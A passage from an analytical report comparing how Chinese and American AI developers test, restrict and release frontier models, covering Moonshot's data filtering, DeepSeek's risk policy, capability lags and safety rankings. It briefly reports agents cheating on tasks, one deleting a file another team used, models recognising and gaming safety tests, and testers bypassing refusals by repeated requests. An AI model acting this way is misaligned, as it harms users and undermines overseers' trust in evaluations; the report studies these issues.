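Moonshot instead filtered material about cyberattacks out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data to keep the model below the highest level in hacking, and planned to publish the weights by November 4 (Dobler 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Filtering the training data suits open weights better than a filter on a server, because a user can't simply switch off the effect. But a model that is good at programming and reasoning may work out how to attack a network without having read much about attacks.

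That may have happened here. In December the UK AI Security Institute found that K3.1 Pro attacked simulated company networks as well as Claude Mythos 5 did (Dobler, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro greift im AISI-Test so gut an wie Mythos 5*). Mythos 5 was then six months old, so Moonshot may still have stayed below the best models. Moonshot made a real effort to reduce the danger but seems to have overestimated how much the filtering would help.

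The test result also affects DeepSeek. If the weights were released as planned, the best open-weight model at hacking is now roughly as good as Mythos 5, at least on this test. In June, the US government had considered Mythos 5 dangerous enough to cut off foreign access to it. A DeepSeek model slightly weaker than the best open-weight model would fall into L1 for cyberattacks, and DeepSeek could publish it without a red-line analysis in that area.

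Ma writes that Alibaba and Tencent have also "reportedly" disclosed new restrictions against misuse, but does not say what they restricted or when. Until either company confirms such a measure, it is safer to attribute the change to DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot than to the whole Chinese industry.

### Why did they change?

The companies themselves give rising capability as the explanation. DeepSeek attributes its policy to a leap in what models can do and to research suggesting that frontier models may already pose systemic risks, according to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026). MiniMax can cite specific results from its own tests. It limited the abilities that worried it and left the rest of M4 on general sale, as the release rule predicts for a developer whose risk appetite stays the same while p rises in one area. The evidence from DeepSeek is weaker because the company has announced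 rules for future models but has not yet held one back under them.

State pressure could have produced some of the same decisions. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) cites a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, which confirmed that the draft export controls cover models with more than 2 trillion parameters. M4 is larger than that. But DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered for open releases and overseas licensing by October, so the controls would not obviously have stopped MiniMax from publishing the weights. MiniMax reserved the Cyber edition for Chinese institutions, which fits an official wish to keep such abilities in the country, but the company may also find domestic institutions easier to check.

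Foreign regulation may have influenced DeepSeek too. Its four risk areas are almost the same as those in the European code of practice, which also uses the term "systemic risk". A company that wants European customers has reason to write a policy European officials will recognize.

DeepSeek's policy more likely borrows the general idea of a safety framework, which American developers had used for years, than imitates their latest statements. 刘 presents the policy alongside OpenAI's description of its training pauses on November 18 and Amodei's essay of November 30. But the policy came out three days after Amodei's essay, which is very little time to write 12 pages and set up a committee, and DeepSeek had commissioned Concordia's assessment before the essay appeared. DeepSeek may have chosen the publication date to join the discussion. MiniMax's special edition for approved institutions looks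 more like a direct copy of an American practice.

Publicity is also a plausible motive, especially for MiniMax, whose investors may take a dangerous model as proof of a good one. The company had advertised its codebreaking two weeks before the launch. But it also admitted that M4 is well behind the leading foreign models, which counts somewhat against this explanation, because a company trying only to impress investors would probably have left that out. DeepSeek had reportedly raised $15 billion in October. A written policy could reassure its investors while barely restricting the company, because the strictest tier will rarely apply to a developer that is usually several months behind the frontier.

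These motives can operate together, but they lead to different predictions about later releases:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Rising capability | Companies restrict models that do well in tests of dangerous abilities and freely publish those that don't, whatever their size |
| State pressure | Restrictions follow official limits, so a harmless model with 2.1 trillion parameters waits while a dangerous one with 1.9 trillion doesn't |
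| Imitation | Companies adopt new measures soon after American ones do, even for models that pose little danger |
| Publicity | Companies announce dangers without publishing test results, and lift restrictions without adding safeguards |

Private records would help even more than later releases. Dated test results from MiniMax could show whether it decided to restrict M4 before or after officials contacted it, and early drafts of DeepSeek's policy could show when work on it began. If a company held back a model and never announced that it had done so, that would be strong evidence that publicity was not the motive.

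MiniMax's handling of the M4 weights will be an early test. If it publishes them on schedule but includes no outside results, the delay will look mostly commercial. If the evaluators find that users can easily restore the hacking abilities and MiniMax keeps the weights closed, it will have given up something of value to prevent harm, because it has a reputation for openness and faces pressure from developers who want to download M4. The first DeepSeek model to reach L3 will be a similar test of that company's policy.

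## Do precautions differ when models of similar capability are compared?

The difference in precautions is smaller, but still present, when each Chinese model is compared with an earlier American model of similar capability. The American developers still tested more before release, published more of their results and kept their strongest models' weights private. The models' behavior differs less clearly by country, because models from some American companies behave worse than those from the leading Chinese companies.

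### How far behind are Chinese models?

The main estimates of the capability lag come from the research group Epoch AI, from CAISI's tests in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, and from the British government's AI Security Institute in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Estimate | Models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
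| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Best Chinese and American public models, five subjects | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese open-weight models and earlier closed ones, hacking | 4 to 7 months |

Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into a single score. Since January, the best open-weight models have been about 8 points, or four months, behind the best closed ones. But 8 points is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight months apart. The same difference in ability can therefore correspond to a longer or shorter lag, depending on which models are at the frontier.

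CAISI borrows a method from school examinations, where a statistician works out the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI finds the values of capability (θ) and difficulty (δ) that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It then compares the dates on which American and Chinese models reached the same θ. On its scale, 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent.

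V4 Pro's measured capability depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's benchmarks, which include some that developers can't see in advance, it was closer to GPT-5, released eight months earlier. CAISI chose its tests before it had the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores to check its setup. But CAISI's parent department has a stake in the answer. When CAISI published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek's models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick declared that "American AI dominates", according to NIST. Still, Epoch AI's average of seven months is close to CAISI's eight, so politics probably didn't produce the result.

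American and Chinese models score almost equally on some measures. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reports a gap of 2.7 percent between the best models in Stanford University's AI Index. A gap in scores doesn't translate directly into a lead in months, and it can be small just because a test has become easy. In CAISI's results, GPT-5.5 beat V4 Pro by 96 percent to 90 on graduate-level science questions, but by 71 percent to 32 on hacking challenges.

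### Why the lag in hacking can differ

Kimi K3 ranked near the leading American models in general ability but scored far below them in hacking. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it ranked third on Artificial Analysis's general index at its launch in July 2026, behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A week later, it scored 32.2 percent on a joint British and American hacking test, while leading American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The test included ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a complete working attack (NIST, 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*).

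One reason for the difference is that an attack has many steps, and a single failure can stop it. AISI built a simulated company network with about 20 machines and a 32-step route through them, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. A model that completes each step 98 percent of the time would finish all 32 steps in 52 percent of attempts (0.98³²). At 95 percent per step, it would finish in only 19 percent. These two models would score nearly the same on a general benchmark of short questions.

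AISI's results fit this explanation. On 70 short hacking tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the long attack, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because AISI has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and because a model may get stuck because it plans poorly rather than because it lacks hacking skill.

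Developers can also change the lag deliberately. Moonshot tried to widen it by filtering Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, while a company that wants to sell security tools might narrow it by adding material about attacks. The frontier can also jump, as it did in April with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI warned that its estimate didn't predict how soon open models would catch up with those two. A fair comparison of precautions should therefore match models on the dangerous ability itself, because models with similar general scores could differ greatly in p, the chance of serious harm.

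### DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI o1

DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, about six weeks after OpenAI released the full version of its reasoning model o1. By DeepSeek's own figures, R1 solved 79.8 percent of the problems from an American mathematics competition and o1 solved 79.2 percent. o1 led by about 4 percentage points on graduate-level science questions.

The safety report OpenAI published with o1 covered weapons, hacking and attempts by the model to evade oversight. Apollo Research ran some of the tests, and the American and British safety institutes also examined o1 before its release. DeepSeek's original report on R1 contained no tests for dangerous abilities. OpenAI kept o1 on its own servers, while anyone could download R1.

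The models' safeguards differed too. When Cisco researchers used an automated method for getting around refusals on 50 harmful requests, R1 refused none. The same method worked 26 percent of the time on o1-preview, an early version of o1. But it also worked 96 percent of the time on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, so weak safeguards were not limited to Chinese models.

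The two companies tested these models differently, but that is little evidence of how willing either was to release something dangerous. Neither company held its model back, and OpenAI sold o1 to the public despite rating it a medium risk. A test also matters to a release decision only if some possible result would change that decision. If DeepSeek's managers were confident that a model of that strength couldn't do much damage, they could have skipped the tests without having a large risk appetite.

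Later Chinese research partly supports that view. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, tested about 20 Chinese and Western models in 2025, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the study. For each danger, the laboratory set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for risks it considered intolerable. In the 2025 edition, no model crossed a red line, and none crossed even the yellow line for hacking. But the researchers couldn't rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. DeepSeek would have needed tests to know that R1 was safe in those areas.

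### DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5

In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about as capable as GPT-5, released in August 2025. OpenAI had treated GPT-5 as High in biological and chemical ability as a precaution, and had added filters to its service. It published a safety report at launch, and outside groups including METR and Apollo Research had tested the model beforehand.

There is much less evidence of precautions for V4 Pro. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, gave DeepSeek an F for risk assessment. This grade covers the tests a company has run on its current flagship, based on evidence available by June 3. CAISI and AISI tested V4 Pro, but only after anyone could download it. An assessment that DeepSeek commissioned from Concordia AI came out in November and covered a later version.

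AISI found that V4 Pro's safeguards hardly slowed its testers. The model sometimes refused hacking tasks, mostly those that involved reverse-engineering software, but the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. This doesn't show how GPT-5's safeguards would have compared, since developers often give government testers a version with weakened safeguards.

Two equally capable models can differ in danger if one is much cheaper to run. An attempt at AISI's long attack cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could make 71 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. In an example with invented success rates, Opus 4.5 succeeds in 5 percent of attempts and V4 Pro in 1 percent. If the attempts are independent, 71 attempts with V4 Pro have a 51 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99⁷¹), ten times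 the chance from one attempt with Opus 4.5.

The eight months between the releases reduced the risk that V4 Pro added, because other companies had improved their defenses and criminals could already try to misuse GPT-5. But OpenAI could watch for suspicious accounts and close them, while DeepSeek can't do this for copies of V4 Pro that other people run.

GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 are a similar pair. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes GLM-5.2 as only a few months behind the leading American models on capability but far behind on safety. The Future of Life Institute also gave Z.ai an F for risk assessment, though it credited the company with some safety research and with preparing for incidents.

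### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5

Mythos 5 and K3.1 Pro are the most useful pair for judging risk appetite because Anthropic, the American developer, held its model back. It gave Mythos 5 only to selected users and offered everyone else the more heavily safeguarded Fable 5. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of K3.1 Pro, which equaled Mythos 5 in AISI's December test, by November 4, about five months later.

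If Moonshot knew how capable K3.1 Pro was and published it as planned, it accepted a risk that Anthropic had refused. The five months gave defenders time to prepare, but they don't fully explain why the two companies decided differently. Moonshot couldn't argue that criminals already had the same ability, because Anthropic had never released Mythos 5 to the public without the extra safeguards.

But Moonshot may not have known, because it expected the filtered training data to limit the model's hacking ability. Dated records of its own tests would settle this. If Moonshot had a result like AISI's before November 4, that would be strong evidence that its risk appetite was larger than Anthropic's. If it didn't run such a test, it was careless about measuring the danger, which is a different fault from knowingly accepting it.

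| Pair (American, Chinese) | Known outside tests before release | Who could use the full model |
|---|---|---|
| o1, R1 | o1 only | Customers of OpenAI; anyone who downloaded R1 |
| GPT-5, V4 Pro | GPT-5 only | Customers of OpenAI; anyone who downloaded V4 Pro |
| Mythos 5, K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Selected users; anyone, if Moonshot kept to its plan |

### What do the safety rankings measure?

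The Future of Life Institute compared nine companies on 37 indicators, and seven experts, including Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing, graded the evidence. Anthropic came first and the French company Mistral last. The overall score runs from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- |
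| OpenAI (US) | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind (US) | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta (US) | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D- |
| xAI (US) | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| Z.ai (China) | 0.88 | F | D- | C- |
| Alibaba (China) | 0.87 | F | D- | C- |
| DeepSeek (China) | 0.47 | F | F | D- |

The American companies average 1.78 and the Chinese ones 0.74, a difference of about one letter grade. The best and worst American companies are two letter grades apart. The difference between the countries accounts for about 43 percent of the variation among all eight companies (measured as the sum of squared distances from their average), and differences within the countries account for the rest.

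Capability probably explains some of the 43 percent, since the three companies at the top of the table also lead in capability. Meta and xAI, which were trying to catch up in the summer of 2026, average 0.99, only a quarter of a grade above the Chinese average. Mistral, a European company also behind the frontier, got an F for risk assessment, as the Chinese companies did.

American and Chinese developers differ more consistently in how they test and document their models than in how the models behave. Each of the five American companies got a better grade than any of the three Chinese ones in the risk assessment and safety frameworks categories, which depend on what a developer did or wrote down. But in the current harms category, which includes benchmarks of how models respond to dangerous requests, Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta and xAI.

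Some of the other indicators favor Western companies. They include reporting to a G7 process, signing the European Union's code of practice and endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organized. A Chinese company could stay out of all three for good reasons unrelated to how much harm it would accept.

A good grade for a framework doesn't guarantee caution either. At the time of the assessment, all five American companies had published frameworks and none of the three Chinese ones had (DeepSeek published its policy in December). But the experts found that xAI had no procedure linking its test results to its release decisions, so its framework is weak evidence of a small risk appetite.

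The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December, covers only how models behave. One of its tests counts how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 software environments. In one, a user asked an agent to free some storage space, and the agent deleted a large file that another team was still using.

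OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 8.0 and 62.8 percent. The two Google models differ so much that a model's score should not be treated as a measure of its developer's risk appetite. A bad score is better evidence of risk appetite if the developer had seen similar results and released the model anyway. OpenAI's first place should also be checked independently, because Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024.

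*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models did worst in the tracker. This is not a difference between countries, even though most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. In Gray Swan's November contest, where people competed to get around models' safeguards, the easiest of 24 models to break was Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, from the American chipmaker Nvidia. Its safeguards failed in 11.4 percent of attempts, compared with 0.3 percent for the most resistant model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra.

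CAISI found in 2025 that when testers used a common method to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, while the American models in the comparison complied with 8 percent. American developers had already shown that better resistance was possible, so DeepSeek would not have needed new science to narrow the gap. That makes the result better evidence of a developer's priorities than most scores, though it may also reflect how many people and chips DeepSeek could spare.

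It also matters which part of a product refuses a request, because only the model's own refusals still apply once someone downloads the weights. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that gives higher scores to models that refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, and it separates refusals by the model from refusals by the service through which users reach it.

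Concordia AI also runs a platform that monitors 15 developers from several countries over time, testing for hacking, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. These industry-wide trends suggest that some problems are hard for developers everywhere.

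Tests of behavior are also becoming less reliable, because models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that, within a few months, Chinese models had gone from almost never noticing tests to noticing them nearly as often as American models. V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. If American models noticed tests more often in the past and behaved better when they did, older comparisons may have made them look safer than they were.

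### Open weights are the clearest difference

The strongest Chinese models usually come with downloadable weights, and the strongest American ones don't. This difference is easy to observe without relying on anyone's safety report. Publishing the weights also rules out many other precautions a developer could take.

A closed service can be fairly safe even with imperfect safeguards. In Gray Swan's test of requests for help with chemical weapons, GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards failed in 1.4 percent of attempts and Gemini 4 Neon's in 5.7 percent. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one in ten succeeds is 13 percent against Astra (1 − 0.986¹⁰) and 44 percent against Neon. But OpenAI or Google can notice a user who keeps trying and close the account. A person running a model at home can try thousands of times without being cut off, or remove the safeguards altogether.

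Mistakes also do more harm when a developer can't withdraw its model. Suppose a model causes 1 unit of harm a day. If the developer discovers this after 10 days and switches off its service, the total harm is 10 units. If the weights are public and people keep using them for 300 days, the total is 300 units. A developer should therefore be much surer of its tests before it publishes weights than before it launches a chatbot.

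Open models also benefit users, as AISI acknowledges. Users can run them without sending data to the developer, adapt them to their own work and rely on them not to change. Researchers need access to weights for some kinds of safety work. Foreign customers gained another reason to use open models in June 2026, when the US government's order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 for everyone. No government can as easily switch off a copy on a customer's own computers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) noted that GLM-5.2 was then second only to Fable in a web development ranking, which made it the highest-ranked model that people could still use. It also cost about a fifth as much to run as GPT-5.5.

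Chinese developers also benefit commercially from releasing free models. USCC describes a loop in which many people adopt a free model, their work improves it, and the improvements attract more users. Outside improvements are especially valuable to a company with few chips. By March 2026, people had built more than 100,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen, the largest family of derived models on Hugging Face.

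These reasons raise the value of publishing, so two developers with the same risk appetite can choose differently. Suppose that publishing the weights instead of only offering a service adds 5 units of expected harm, and that both companies have a = 1. An American company that would gain 4 units by publishing keeps the model closed. A Chinese company would gain 8 units because it has few chips and few paying customers, so it publishes the model.

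Chinese companies have withheld model weights when it suited their business, which supports the commercial explanation. Alibaba sold access to Qwen3-Max in 2025 without publishing the weights, and MiniMax later did the same with M2.7. Meta, which earned its money from advertising, published the weights of its Llama models for years, so American companies can also choose to release weights when giving a model away costs them little.

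OpenAI's gpt-oss, an open-weight model released in August 2025, was about as strong as the leading Chinese open-weight models of that summer. OpenAI had postponed the release in July to run more safety tests, and Altman pointed out that the company couldn't take the weights back once they were public. OpenAI's researchers then trained a copy to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, since someone else might do the same. Even this version stayed below the High level in OpenAI's safety framework. Outside experts reviewed the method.

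DeepSeek published no comparable tests when it released R1, although R1 and OpenAI's model were both open and neither was at the frontier. The difference in testing therefore doesn't come only from American companies keeping their models closed. OpenAI had more money and staff for such work, but retraining and testing one model costs little compared with building it.

In 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek looked more alike in their willingness to publish model weights than their reputations suggest. OpenAI gave away a model weaker than its best (GPT-5 followed two days later) and DeepSeek gave away its best, but the two models were roughly similar in strength, and a model's strength matters to an attacker while its rank within the company does not. By late 2026, American and Chinese developers looked less alike. Moonshot planned to publish a model that equaled Mythos 5 at attacking networks, and no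 American developer is known to have published the weights of a model as good at hacking.

### How much can missing reports hide?

When models of similar capability are compared, American and Chinese developers still differ in testing before release, access for outside testers, and whether they release the weights of very capable models to the public. The first two are partly differences in documentation. American companies have published far more about their precautions, but outsiders can't distinguish a Chinese developer that tests carefully and publishes nothing from one that doesn't test.

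A developer that publishes no test results may still have run tests, and this is more likely where companies publish less often. Imagine 100 developers, of which 50 test for dangerous abilities. If nine out of ten testers publish their results, 5 of the 55 silent developers have tested, or 9 percent. If only three out of ten publish, 35 of the 85 silent developers have tested, or 41 percent. Because publishing is normal among American companies, silence from one would be stronger evidence that it had not tested than silence from a Chinese company.

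Chinese developers do some testing out of public view. DeepSeek added safety results for R1 eight months after releasing it, and MiniMax described dangerous abilities it had found while testing M4. The Future of Life Institute links American companies' fuller safety frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe, so even a company that gives little weight to harm might have published such a framework.

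Z.ai has less of an excuse for not publishing a safety framework because, under its earlier name, Zhipu, it signed international commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul that called for companies to publish one by February 2025. The institute found none in June 2026, though the company may have good unpublished procedures.
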